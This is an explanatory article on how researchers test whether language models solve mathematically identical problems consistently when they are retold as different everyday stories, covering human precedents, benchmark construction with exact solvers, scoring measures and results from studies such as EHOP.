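# Do language models give the same answer when a mathematical problem is told as a different story?

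## What makes two differently told problems the same

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People now use these programs for practical problems that involve mathematics, such as planning a trip or dividing a budget, and describe the problems in everyday words. The same mathematics can therefore be described in many ways. To test whether a model handles all of them equally well, researchers use isomorphic problems, which have the same mathematical structure but are told differently. Psychologists have used such problems to study people since the 1960s.

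Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, tell one small problem in two ways. The textbook version uses a graph, which is a set of nodes with connections, or edges, between some of them. This graph has four nodes, numbered 1 to 4, with edges connecting node 1 to nodes 3 and 4, and node 2 to node 4. The task, known as graph colouring, is to colour the nodes with as few colours as possible so that no two connected nodes share a colour. In the everyday version, a teacher wants to put four students into as few groups as possible, with no two friends in the same group because they would distract each other. Student 1 is friends with students 3 and 4, and student 2 is friends with student 4.

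Replacing "node" with "student", "connected" with "friends" and "colour" with "group" turns the textbook problem into the teacher's. The solution carries over too. One colour is not enough, because some nodes are connected. With two colours, if node 1 is red, nodes 3 and 4 must be blue, because both are connected to it. They can share a colour because they are not connected to each other. Node 2 is connected only to node 4, so it must be red. The teacher should therefore put students 1 and 2 in one group and students 3 and 4 in the other, and no other division into two groups works.

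Two problems are isomorphic when their parts can be matched one to one so that the matching turns every solution of one into a solution of the other. The cover story is the setting, characters and objects used to tell the problem, here the classroom. The textbook version also has a thin cover story, about colours. A surface feature is anything in the wording that can change without changing the correct solution, such as the word "student" or the order in which the teacher lists the friendships.

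Everyday stories bring expectations with them, and the writer of a true isomorph has to rule out any that would add a constraint. In the version by Duchnowski and colleagues, the teacher adds that the groups need not all be the same size. The colouring problem needs no such statement, but a reader who knows classrooms might assume equal groups, and with a different set of friendships that assumption would change the answer.

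With only four students, you can check the answer by listing every possibility. There are 15 ways to divide four students into groups, and ten of them put at least one pair of friends together. Of the other five, one uses two groups, three use three groups, and one leaves every student alone, so the division above is the best possible. An exact solver is a program guaranteed to find the correct or optimal answer, either by an exhaustive search like this one or by a method proved to be exact. It takes in only the numbers and the constraints, which are the same in both tellings, so a researcher can use its result to check a model's answers to both.

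A language model may answer such a question at once or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question is a common way to prompt a chain of thought. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

The central case is a change like replacing nodes with students, which alters the story but not the numbers, the rule or the answer. If a model solves many problems in one version and fails on the same problems in the other, the difference is due to the story, unless it arose by chance. Researchers also change problems in ways that look similar but test something else.

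One such alteration gives the problem new numbers. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, use an algebra problem in which George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and takes six hours for the whole trip. The problem asks how far out of town he rode. In a second version, the bus travels at 10 miles per hour, George walks at 2, and the trip takes five hours. Nath and colleagues call the pair isomorphic, in a looser sense of the word. Both problems can be solved by dividing the distance out of town by each speed, adding the two times, and setting the sum equal to the length of the trip. But the correct answers differ, at 360/23 miles (about 15.7) for the first version and 25/3 miles (about 8.3) for the second. Changing the numbers is a good way to catch a model that has memorised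 the answer to a published problem, but a poor way to study cover stories, because the story has hardly changed and the arithmetic may have become easier or harder.

Inverting a problem's rule is different from retelling its story, even when the inverted problem is isomorphic to the original. Duchnowski and colleagues also pose colouring problems in which no two nodes *without* a line between them may share a colour. On the four-node network above, nodes 1 and 2 must now differ, as must 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, so the answer pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. To keep the inverted problems exactly as hard as the originals, they also replace the network with its complement, which has a line wherever the original had none. The two reversals cancel, so the original colouring is correct again and the two problems are isomorphic. But a model can fail the inverted problem by applying the familiar rule, which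 would be a failure to follow instructions, unrelated to the story.

The last alteration describes the same choice as a gain or as a loss. Suppose someone who has £100 must choose between keeping £40 for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of keeping it all. The outcomes and probabilities are the same if the choice is described as one between losing £60 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of losing it all. This difference in wording, which psychologists call framing, often changes what people choose. Such choices usually have no correct answer for an exact solver to compute, because a cautious person and a bold one can reasonably prefer different options. The only requirement is that the same person choose the same way both times.

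### Why the story should not matter, and why it might

Someone reasoning formally about the teacher's problem first formalises it, turning the words into variables, constraints and a goal. If *g*₁ is the group of student 1, *g*₂ the group of student 2, and so on, the friendships become three constraints, *g*₁ ≠ *g*₃, *g*₁ ≠ *g*₄ and *g*₂ ≠ *g*₄, and the goal is to use as few different values as possible. Formalising the colouring problem gives the same constraints and goal, though the variables may have different names. The rest of the calculation does not depend on whether the problem was about a teacher or a network.

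If a solver formalises both tellings correctly and then works only with the formal version, it must do equally well on both. If it does worse on one, either it formalised that telling incorrectly or a later step still depended on wording that the formalisation should have removed. Doing equally well means having equal success rates over many problems. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same text can end in different answers, and a single mismatched pair proves little.

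But learning to predict text doesn't force a model to work this way. Textbooks and websites contain many worked solutions to graph colouring under that name and in standard vocabulary, but far fewer to the problem of the teacher with distractible students. A model could learn what usually follows a mention of graphs and colours without ever connecting it to friends and groups. Duchnowski and colleagues describe the issue as "reasoning vs. reciting". They argue that models should be about equally accurate on both tellings if they reason, but more accurate on the textbook telling if they recite.

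The prediction is reasonable, but it is not conclusive by itself. A gap in accuracy might arise because the model misreads the story, even though it can solve the abstract problem. Equal accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model might have seen many examples of both tellings. A story can also help the model if it describes something familiar enough to suggest the right answer.

### Cover stories and human solvers

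People do not always treat formally identical problems as the same either. Changing the cover story can turn a puzzle that nearly everyone fails into one that most people solve, and it can make a two-minute problem take half an hour.

The best-known case is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In one version, four cards each have a number on one side and a colour on the other, and the visible sides show 3, 8, blue and red. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The answer is the 8 and the red card, because only a card that is even and not blue can break the rule. Many people choose the blue card, which cannot break the rule whatever number is on the back. In Wason's own study, which used letters and numbers, fewer than one person in ten found the correct answer.

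Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, and each card represents a customer in a bar. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people see at once that they must check the beer drinker's age and what the 16-year-old is drinking. The cards in the two versions match one to one, with beer in place of the 8 and 16 in place of the red card. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby took results like these as evidence that people have a specialised ability to spot cheats, but others have disputed this interpretation.

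The two versions may also differ as problems. The solver has to test whether the card rule is true, whereas the drinking rule stays in force however the customers behave, and the solver looks for someone breaking it. Some psychologists add that ordinary readers do not understand the "if" in the card rule as logicians do. To that extent, the versions differ in more than their story, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole improvement to the bar setting.

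The Tower of Hanoi allows a cleaner comparison. In the standard puzzle, three disks of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the solver moves one disk at a time to get from one arrangement to another. In articles beginning in 1974, John Hayes and Herbert Simon retold it as a story about three monsters of different sizes with globes of different sizes. The monsters pass the globes back and forth in "Monster Move" problems, while in "Monster Change" problems each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size.

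| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg may move | Only the largest globe that a monster holds may move | Of monsters with globes of the same size, only the largest may change its globe |
| No disk may go on top of a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster holding a larger one | No globe may take the size of a globe that a larger monster holds |

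The monster stories reverse the sizes, so a large globe or a large monster corresponds to a small disk. Otherwise the versions match exactly, with the same 27 permitted arrangements and the same legal moves between them.

The solution times differ widely. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, report that Hayes and Simon's subjects took about twice as long over Monster Change as over Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon later tested a wider set of retellings, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with disks and pegs. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, give average times of under two minutes for the Tower of Hanoi and about half an hour for Monster Change. The ratio is only approximate, because average times for Monster Change on paper have ranged from 14 minutes in one group to 42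 in another. Lewis and Spoor attribute this spread to differences between the participants.

Since the versions share the same moves and the same shortest solutions, the difference in difficulty must come from what the solver has to do to make a move. Kotovsky and Kushmerick trace it to working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is thinking about. To check a move in Monster Move, the solver compares two globes, which takes longer when different monsters hold them. In Monster Change, the solver must imagine the globe at its new size before comparing. Timings of individual moves fit this account. People spent most of their time wandering, and ended that phase no closer to the goal than they began. Once practice had made the rules easy enough to remember, they could plan two moves ahead and finished within a minute or so, at much the same speed in every version. A computer simulation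 with room for about five items in working memory accounts for both phases and the order of difficulty.

Lewis and Spoor doubt that memory is the main difficulty. They argue that people have no ready mental picture of a move in Monster Change because real objects do not change size at will. Their students who could click on monsters on a screen solved the problem in half the time of those using pencil and paper, although they tried more than twice as many moves. Only six students worked on paper, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Both explanations rest on limits of human minds. A language model has the full text of the rules in its input throughout, so if it also does worse on one telling than another, the cause may well be different.

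When psychologists in the 1970s replaced the missionaries and cannibals of the river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, neither the solution times nor the pattern of moves changed measurably. *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) helps to explain why. It uses the term "representational effect" for the finding that isomorphic versions of a problem can produce very different behaviour, and it ranks the sources of the effect. Swapping one set of objects for another usually matters least. Whether solvers must remember a rule or can see it in the situation matters more. In one of the paper's retellings of the Tower of Hanoi, a waitress moves oranges between plates, and the solver has to memorise every rule. In another, she moves full cups of coffee that stack, and two of the rules don't need to be stated, because a cup with another on top of it cannot move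 and a small cup set on a larger one would spill the coffee. The 24 students who worked with objects of this second kind made no errors.

These experiments measure how hard a retold problem is for someone new to it. Related studies test whether people who know the solution to one version can use it in another. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) trained people on a Move problem and then gave them Change problems. The training did not help on the first Change problem, and clearly helped only by the third.

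*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) shows that people often fail to apply a story they remember to a parallel problem unless they are told it might help. The subjects first memorised three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode under any large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that converge on the fortress from all sides. The subjects then read about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The parallel solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten or fewer thinks of this without a relevant story. Of the subjects told that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 found the solution. Without the hint, 3 out of 15 did, and two of these three gave only part of it. Both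 groups had remembered the fortress story equally well.

The groups were small, and Gick and Holyoak note that the two problems are "not perfectly isomorphic", because the mines threaten the army while the rays threaten the tissue. A larger follow-up, which used the fortress story without any distracting stories, gave a similar but weaker result. Before receiving the hint, 43% of the subjects had found the solution, and 76% had found it by the end. About a third of the subjects, then, could apply the story's solution once someone pointed to the story but had not noticed on their own that it applied.

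## How matched problems are built and scored against an exact solver

The surest way to test whether the story changes a model's answer is to start with one mathematical problem and write different stories around it. Every version then has the same numbers and the same correct answer, which an exact solver can compute before any model is tested.

### From numbers to stories

An instance is a problem with all its numbers filled in. In the knapsack problem, the solver chooses which items to pack so that their total value is as high as possible and their total weight stays within the bag's capacity. Here is a constructed instance, for a bag with a capacity of 6:

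| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

A program draws the numbers for each instance at random, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same instance in training. Duchnowski and colleagues generated 25 instances at each of six sizes, which ranged from 4 to 24 items for their knapsack problems.

Next, an exact solver finds the best answer. Three items allow eight selections, including the empty one. Two are too heavy, because items 1 and 2 together weigh 7 and all three weigh 9. The best of the remaining six is items 2 and 3, which weigh exactly 6 and are worth 9. With 24 items there are almost 17 million selections, so Duchnowski and colleagues used optimisation software (Gurobi and Google OR-Tools) that guarantees an optimal answer.

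The researcher then turns the instance into stories. In one story by Duchnowski and colleagues, each customer at a lemonade stand offers a price for a certain amount of lemonade. With the numbers above, the owner has 6 gallons, and the offers are $5 for 3 gallons, $6 for 4 and $3 for 2. The owner earns the most, $9, by accepting the second and third offers. Like the original problem, the story has to state that the owner must fill each order completely or refuse it. Otherwise the owner could fill the first order and sell the other 3 gallons in part-orders at $1.50 a gallon, for $9.50 in total, and the solver's answer would be wrong for that story.

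Fixed sentence patterns are the safest way to write many stories. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses them for satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. Each condition requires at least one of two statements to be true. Six sets of patterns turn the same list into different stories, such as dividing people into teams or locking doors. A condition in the team version reads "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team". Since each condition always produces the same kind of sentence, a program can turn the text back into the original list.

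Such text is stiff, so researchers also have language models write the stories, and must then check that no condition was added or lost. Es-sebbani and colleagues had a model write a paragraph for each condition in the style of a spy, heist or detective story. A model then identified from each paragraph which two characters the condition concerned and what it stated about each. If the result differed from the original condition, the writing model tried again up to three times, and if it still failed, the researchers used a fixed pattern instead. About 95% of the paragraphs passed on the first attempt, and about 3% were replaced with fixed patterns.

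Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked the 2,100 satisfiability puzzles in *SATBench* in two ways. In one, a language model compared each condition in the story with the original formula. In the other, a language model translated the whole story back into a formula, and an exact solver tested whether that formula had a solution. They discarded any puzzle whose result differed from the original formula's, and checked 100 examples by hand.

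The solver check misses some errors because it compares only whether a solution exists. A solvable puzzle stays solvable if the story drops a condition, and an unsolvable puzzle stays unsolvable if the story adds one, so the check cannot catch either change. Both groups also compared the conditions one by one, which can catch these errors but relies on a language model reading correctly.

### Reversing a rule without changing the difficulty

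With the same care, a researcher can reverse a problem's rule while keeping the problem exactly as hard, as Duchnowski and colleagues did with the colouring problem. In their reversed knapsack problem, the goal is to choose a set of items with the *least* total value whose combined weight is *at least* the weight of all the items minus the original capacity.

In the constructed instance, the items weigh 9 in total, so the minimum weight is 9 − 6 = 3. Item 3 alone is too light. Item 1 weighs exactly 3, and its value of 5 is lower than that of any other selection that is heavy enough. The answer is item 1, the item left out of the original bag.

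This always works, because every selection of items to pack is also a selection of items to leave behind. The packed items weigh at most 6 exactly when the remaining items weigh at least 3. Since the items are worth 14 in total, packing the most value means leaving the least value behind. The selections in the two problems match one to one, and an exhaustive search takes the same number of steps in both.

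The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and the reversed problem asks for the longest. Duchnowski and colleagues replaced each distance *d* with *m* − *d* + *s*, where *m* is the largest distance in the instance and *s* is a random whole number that is the same for every pair of cities. A round trip through *n* cities has *n* legs, so a trip of length *L* now has length *n*(*m* + *s*) − *L*. The shortest trip under the old distances is therefore the longest under the new ones.

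Matched problems can also state the same rule positively or negatively. In *SATQuest* (2025), each condition becomes a friend's taste in cookies. In one version, a friend is happy if she gets crunchy A, chewy B or crunchy C. In the other, she is unhappy only if she gets chewy A, crunchy B and chewy C. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but the second requires the reader to handle a negation. Both use the same cookie story, so a lower score on the second could reflect trouble with negation.

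### Running the model and sorting its answers

Each version goes to the model in a fresh session. In a shared conversation, the model could copy its first answer or detect that the problems match. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) also switched off tools, web access and memory, and fixed the prompts and scoring rules before testing. Fixing them in advance prevents a researcher from rewording a story until it produces the expected failure.

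Duchnowski and colleagues sort the answers into four classes. For the constructed knapsack, these could be:

| Answer | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Pack the light ones" | Unreadable | It does not list any items |
| 1, 2 | Rule-breaking | The items weigh 7 |
| 1, 3 | Suboptimal | The items fit but are worth only 8 |
| 2, 3 | Optimal | The items fit and are worth 9 |

Only optimal answers count as correct. The suboptimal answer here comes from a simple rule of thumb, which is to take the items in order of value per unit of weight and skip any that no longer fit. A model that follows such a rule can score well on easy instances, so Duchnowski and colleagues built a second set from instances on which their rules of thumb fail.

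The class of an answer can matter as much as its correctness. Nath and colleagues keep badly formatted answers and count them as wrong because they also use up a user's time and money. Es-sebbani and colleagues do the same with answers that break off at the length limit. Both choices are reasonable, but if one story leads a model to write more, more of its answers will reach the limit, and its accuracy on that story will fall even if its reasoning was sound. Reporting the four classes separately for each version shows when this happens.

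Questions with only two possible answers bring another problem, because a model can often be right just by favoring one answer. On one kind of satisfiability problem with 20 conditions, Es-sebbani and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered that a solution existed 96.7% of the time, but none of the solutions it gave worked. It also reported a solution for 88% of the problems that had none. Es-sebbani and colleagues therefore require the model to write out its solution, which a program checks against every condition.

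Many problems have several correct answers. In a colouring problem, the names of the colours can be swapped, and a round trip can start in any city. An exact solver may return only one of these answers, so a scorer that accepts only that one will mark other correct answers wrong. A better scorer checks that an answer obeys the rules and then compares its value with the best possible value. Es-sebbani and colleagues accepted any solution that works, whereas Zeevi and colleagues scored all 4,096 possible answers to each of their problems and kept only problems with a single best answer.

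Ties also make consistency harder to score, because a model may give different correct answers to two versions. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) uses puzzles with exactly two, four or six solutions, changes the labels or the order of the facts, and translates every answer back into the original labels to check whether the model chose the same solution each time. Researchers should decide before the test whether two different optimal answers count as matching.

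### When the correct answer is a probability

Some problems leave the solver uncertain, and the exact answer is then a probability. In another constructed example, four cells, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, may each hide a mine. Exactly one of *a*, *b* and *c* holds a mine, and so does exactly one of *c* and *d*. Writing 1 for a mine and 0 for an empty cell gives two equations:

*a* + *b* + *c* = 1
*c* + *d* = 1

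If *c* holds a mine, the other three cells are empty. If *c* is empty, *d* must hold a mine, and so must either *a* or *b*. That leaves three arrangements: a mine in *c* alone, mines in *a* and *d*, or mines in *b* and *d*. If the three are equally likely, *c* holds a mine with probability 1/3 and *d* with probability 2/3. The probabilities are the same if the story is about faulty bulbs in a string of lights.

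The story must make clear that the arrangements are equally likely. Suppose instead that each cell independently had a one-in-five chance of holding a mine before the clues were given. The arrangement with one mine would then be more likely than either arrangement with two, and the probability for *c* would rise to 2/3. A retelling that suggests mines are rare could therefore change the correct answer without changing either equation.

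The natural score for a stated probability is its distance from the exact one. A model that answers 1/2 for cell *c* in both stories is off by 1/6 each time, so it is consistent but wrong. If the question is which cell is safest to open, *a*, *b* and *c* are all correct, because each has a 1/3 probability of holding a mine. Scoring that choice by whether the cell holds a mine would make the score depend partly on luck, since even the safest choice hits a mine one time in three.

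The researcher also has to decide how precise an answer must be. Nath and colleagues avoid this decision by using only problems with exact answers and requiring whole numbers, terminating decimals or reduced fractions. If the answer is 1/3, 0.33 is marked wrong.

### Measuring the difference between versions

After scoring, the researcher has a grid with a row for each version and a column for each problem. Here is a constructed grid for ten problems in two versions:

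| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Story | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Let *N* be the number of problems, *B* the number the model gets right in both versions, *T* the number it gets right only in the textbook version, and *S* the number it gets right only in the story version. Here *N* = 10 and *B* = *T* = *S* = 3. For more than two versions, let *k* be the number of versions and *A*₁ to *A*ₖ the model's accuracy on each.

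| Measure | Formula | Value in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the textbook version | (*B* + *T*) / *N* | 60% |
| Accuracy on the story version | (*B* + *S*) / *N* | 60% |
| Accuracy gap | (*T* − *S*) / *N* | 0 |
| Flip rate | (*T* + *S*) / *N* | 60% |
| Largest-minus-smallest gap | max(*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ) − min(*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ) | 0 |
| Mean accuracy over versions | (*A*₁ + … + *A*ₖ) / *k* | 60% |
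| Share right in every version | problems right in all *k* versions / *N* | 30% |
| Consistency | problems with matching answers in all *k* versions / *N* | 40% |

The consistency value assumes that the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions of problem 10. If the two wrong answers differed, consistency would be 30%.

The model is equally accurate on both versions, yet it gets six of the ten problems right in only one version. The accuracy gap doesn't show this because the three flips in one direction cancel the three in the other. Chun and Elkins (2026) report a real case in *The Paradox of Robustness*. They added emotional or neutral text to requests such as loan applications, where fixed rules determine the correct decision. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, or 2.9%. Emotional text made the decision more favourable in 45% of these 194 pairs and less favourable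 in 55%, so the overall approval rate hardly changed.

Flips can also be split by direction. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures how often a correct answer becomes wrong after rewording and how often a wrong one becomes correct. It compares the original answer with the majority answer over several rewordings, so it doesn't show flips in individual rewordings. In the constructed grid, the model loses three of the six problems it got right in the textbook version and gains three of the four it got wrong.

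Nath and colleagues use the largest-minus-smallest gap to compare three forms of each problem: a story, an equation in symbols and the equation in words. *DynaMath* (2024), a test of mathematics questions with images, generates ten variants of each question and reports both the mean accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in all ten. That share depends heavily on the number of variants. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each variant would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, even if the changes had no effect on its accuracy.

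All of these measures can make a weak model look robust. If a model solves 5% of the textbook problems, a new story cannot lower its accuracy by more than 5 points, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, score models' robustness, with 1 meaning no loss from renaming the symbols in a problem. GPT-4o mini scores 0.990 and o3 scores 0.940, although GPT-4o mini solves about 4% of the original problems and o3 solves more than half. Hao and colleagues warn that a high score for a weak model is not evidence of robustness, and recommend reporting accuracy next to it.

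### Separating the effect of a story from chance

A model can also flip on an unchanged problem because its word choice is partly random. If it has a 60% chance of solving each problem, two independent runs on the same text will disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the problems on average. That is close to the 60% in the constructed grid, so those six flips could easily be due to chance. The flip rate between two versions is meaningful only when compared with the flip rate between repeated runs on one version.

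The chance rate can be high even when overall accuracy looks steady. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests models on software problems that require machine-checked proofs, ran Claude Opus 4.8 four times on the same set. Accuracy was close to 50% each time, but the model solved 72.2% of the problems at least once and only 23.6% every time, so almost half had mixed results. On average, two of these runs therefore disagreed on between 24% and 32% of the problems.

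The rate differs between tasks, so a rate measured in one study cannot be assumed to hold in another. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that only 221 of 4,116 results, or 5.4%, changed between two runs, but cautions that two runs are too few to distinguish ordinary randomness from a temporary fault during one of them. Chun and Elkins ran every prompt 20 times. Nath and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. This removes most of the variation, but a single run still shows only one answer, and the model may have been close to choosing another.

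McNemar's test is the usual check for the accuracy gap. It uses only the flips, which are the problems that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. If the story makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Suppose that, on 100 problems, a model gets 10 right only in the textbook version and 2 right only in the story. The accuracy gap is 8 points, and 12 coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 34 and 26, the gap would still be 8 points, but 60 tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The gap is therefore strong evidence in the first case but very weak evidence in the second. These counts are available only when the problems are matched.

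Hao and colleagues used this test on 1,051 competition problems, and Zeevi and colleagues used it on 48 matched cases. It can't show that flips are unusually common, because three flips in each direction fit its null hypothesis exactly. For that, a researcher can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples problems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure for each sample. The spread over a thousand or more samples shows how much the result depends on which problems were in the set.

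When a problem is drawn, all its versions must be drawn with it. Es-sebbani and colleagues tested ten logical formulas in six versions each at every setting, and averaged over the versions before testing for significance. Treating the 60 answers as independent would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

Any rewording might cause a difference larger than the variation between repeated runs, so such a difference is not necessarily due to the story. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with medical exam questions. The model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 14 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of these were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

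Yang and colleagues also found that answers changed more often when a paraphrase changed more words. In one task, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed text rose from 5% to 60%. A new cover story replaces most of the nouns and many of the verbs in a problem, so a fair comparison needs a paraphrase that keeps the old story but changes about as much text. Otherwise, researchers may attribute changed answers to the new story when any equally heavy rewording would have caused them.

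### Other explanations for a difference

Stories are usually longer than textbook problems. In the tests by Duchnowski and colleagues, a textbook colouring problem with three connections takes 135 words, and the same problem told as a party invitation takes 222. They regard the differences in length as too small to explain their results, but a version that is 64% longer gives a model more to read before it reaches the constraints. Chun and Elkins control for length. In one of their cases, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, when the rules require 680. One version adds an account of the applicant's hardship, and another adds neutral text, for example about a botanical garden, whose length is within 10% of that account's.

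They also include a version that changes the applicant's score to 700, which changes the correct decision. Without it, a model that refused every application would look perfectly robust. The models responded correctly to such changes 82% of the time overall, but only about half the time in two cases about disputed grades. Chun and Elkins attribute the lower rate to difficulty interpreting the rules on documentation.

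A story may contain extra information, such as a hint that the teacher's groups should be equal in size or that mines are rare. Even details that don't change the answer can make the ones that matter harder to find. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that accuracy was similar across their six sets of fixed patterns but about 25 points lower when a model had written the conditions as narrative paragraphs. Because the logic was the same, they attributed the drop mainly to the difficulty of finding the conditions in the prose. Comparing a terse textbook problem with a wordy story therefore mixes the effects of setting and writing style, so it is fairer to compare two stories written in the same style.

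Unfamiliar vocabulary can lower accuracy even if the setting does not matter. Hao and colleagues isolate this effect by renaming only a problem's symbols, using descriptive phrases, unrelated nouns, misleading mathematical terms or random strings. If a new story also introduces strange names, a version with those names in the original setting can separate the effect of the names from that of the setting.

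Memorised problems bias the comparison towards the published version. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) tested for memorisation by giving models the beginning of ten problems from a public library and having them complete the text. GPT-4 appeared to have memorised four of the problems, Claude 4 five and DeepSeek-R1 six, although one of DeepSeek-R1's completions was generic enough to be a lucky guess. The test can miss cases, because a model that cannot complete the text may still have learned the solution. Models can also recognise a known problem in a new story, as they did with some of the well-known probability exercises disguised in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026).

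Random instances prevent a model from recalling the answer to a particular problem, but the model may still know the general type of problem. The comparison between textbook and story versions is meant to detect this familiarity, so there is no reason to remove it.

An error in the answer key distorts the comparison most when it affects only one version of a problem. If both versions share a wrong answer, a model that solves them correctly is marked wrong on both, which lowers its accuracy without creating a gap between versions. Errors in only one version are more likely when the numbers change, because each version then needs its own key. Hao and colleagues had the model o3 review their problems and keys for 15 rounds and checked a tenth of the problems separately, without finding substantive errors. But o3 also helped to write the variants and was one of the models they tested, which might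 have given it an advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar double role in the study by Zeevi and colleagues.

The versions may also fail to be isomorphic, for example if a lemonade seller can fill part of an order in one version but the other allows no partial choices. Versions with new numbers are not strictly isomorphic either. Nath and colleagues exclude these from each model's largest-minus-smallest gap, and Hao and colleagues report results for changed numbers separately from those for renamed symbols. An exact solver alone cannot detect a faulty retelling, because the story is not part of its input.

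## Optimisation problems in textbook and everyday form

The teacher's problem and the lemonade stand both come from Everyday Hard Optimization Problems (EHOP), the dataset that Duchnowski and colleagues built to compare textbook and everyday tellings. Its three underlying problems are graph colouring, the knapsack problem and the travelling salesman problem (routing). All three are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large instance quickly. A round trip through 4 cities has 3 possible routes, counting a route and its reverse as one, but a round trip through 9 cities has 20,160.

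Each problem has a textbook version and three everyday stories:

| Problem | Textbook version | Everyday stories |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Colour a network with as few colours as possible | Put students in groups without their friends; invite friends to birthday parties without their exes; assign taekwondo fighters to warm-up rooms without their opponents |
| Knapsack | Fill a bag with the most valuable items | Accept offers at a lemonade stand; choose sights to see in Paris in limited time; buy party decorations on a budget |
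| Routing | Find the shortest round trip through several cities | Order daily tasks to save time between them; order physical activities so that similar ones do not follow each other; seat United Nations representatives around a table with the least tension between neighbours |

All four versions also exist with the rule reversed, which makes eight versions of every instance. The stories give a reason for the reversal. The teacher now wants the groups to have fun, so only friends may share a group. The lemonade seller does not want to seem greedy, so the goal is to earn as little as possible while selling at least a set amount.

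The dataset has 150 random instances of each problem. A harder set adds 150 knapsack, 150 routing and 100 colouring instances on which simple rules of thumb fail. Those rules solve almost every network of four or five nodes, so the harder colouring instances have six to nine nodes. In total, the dataset contains 6,800 problem descriptions.

### Models and prompts

Duchnowski and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested Qwen3-32B with and without its "thinking mode", in which it works as a reasoning model.

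The standard models attempted each problem with several prompts. One prompt began with an example that gave only the answer, and another began with an example that showed the steps as well. A third had no example and ended with "Let's think step by step". Each example was told in the same way as the problem, so a model attempting a teacher's problem was first shown a different one with its solution. This probably makes the everyday versions easier than they would be in real use, where the user would not supply a solved example.

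With a fourth prompt, the model wrote a Python program instead of solving the problem itself. The program had to state the problem as an integer linear program, in which the variables are whole numbers and the constraints and goal use only sums and fixed multiples of those variables. The exact solver Gurobi then found the best solution, and the model turned the solver's output into an answer to the original question. The reasoning models either solved the problem without an example or wrote a program in the same way.

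### New stories and reversed rules

The table shows how often GPT-4o and R1 found an optimal answer on the random instances. The last two columns give the change from the textbook version in percentage points. The story column is an average over the three stories, and the reversed column is for problems that keep the textbook setting but reverse the rule.

| Model and method | Problem | Textbook | Everyday stories | Reversed rule |
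|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, worked example | Colouring | 60.0% | −4.7 | −59.3 |
| | Knapsack | 50.0% | −2.2 | −4.7 |
| | Routing | 37.3% | −9.1 | −9.3 |
| GPT-4o, code for a solver | Colouring | 56.0% | −43.8 | −41.3 |
| | Knapsack | 89.3% | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| | Routing | 86.0% | −37.1 | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no example | Colouring | 100.0% | −2.9 | −62.0 |
| | Knapsack | 62.7% | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| | Routing | 34.7% | −12.0 | −6.7 |

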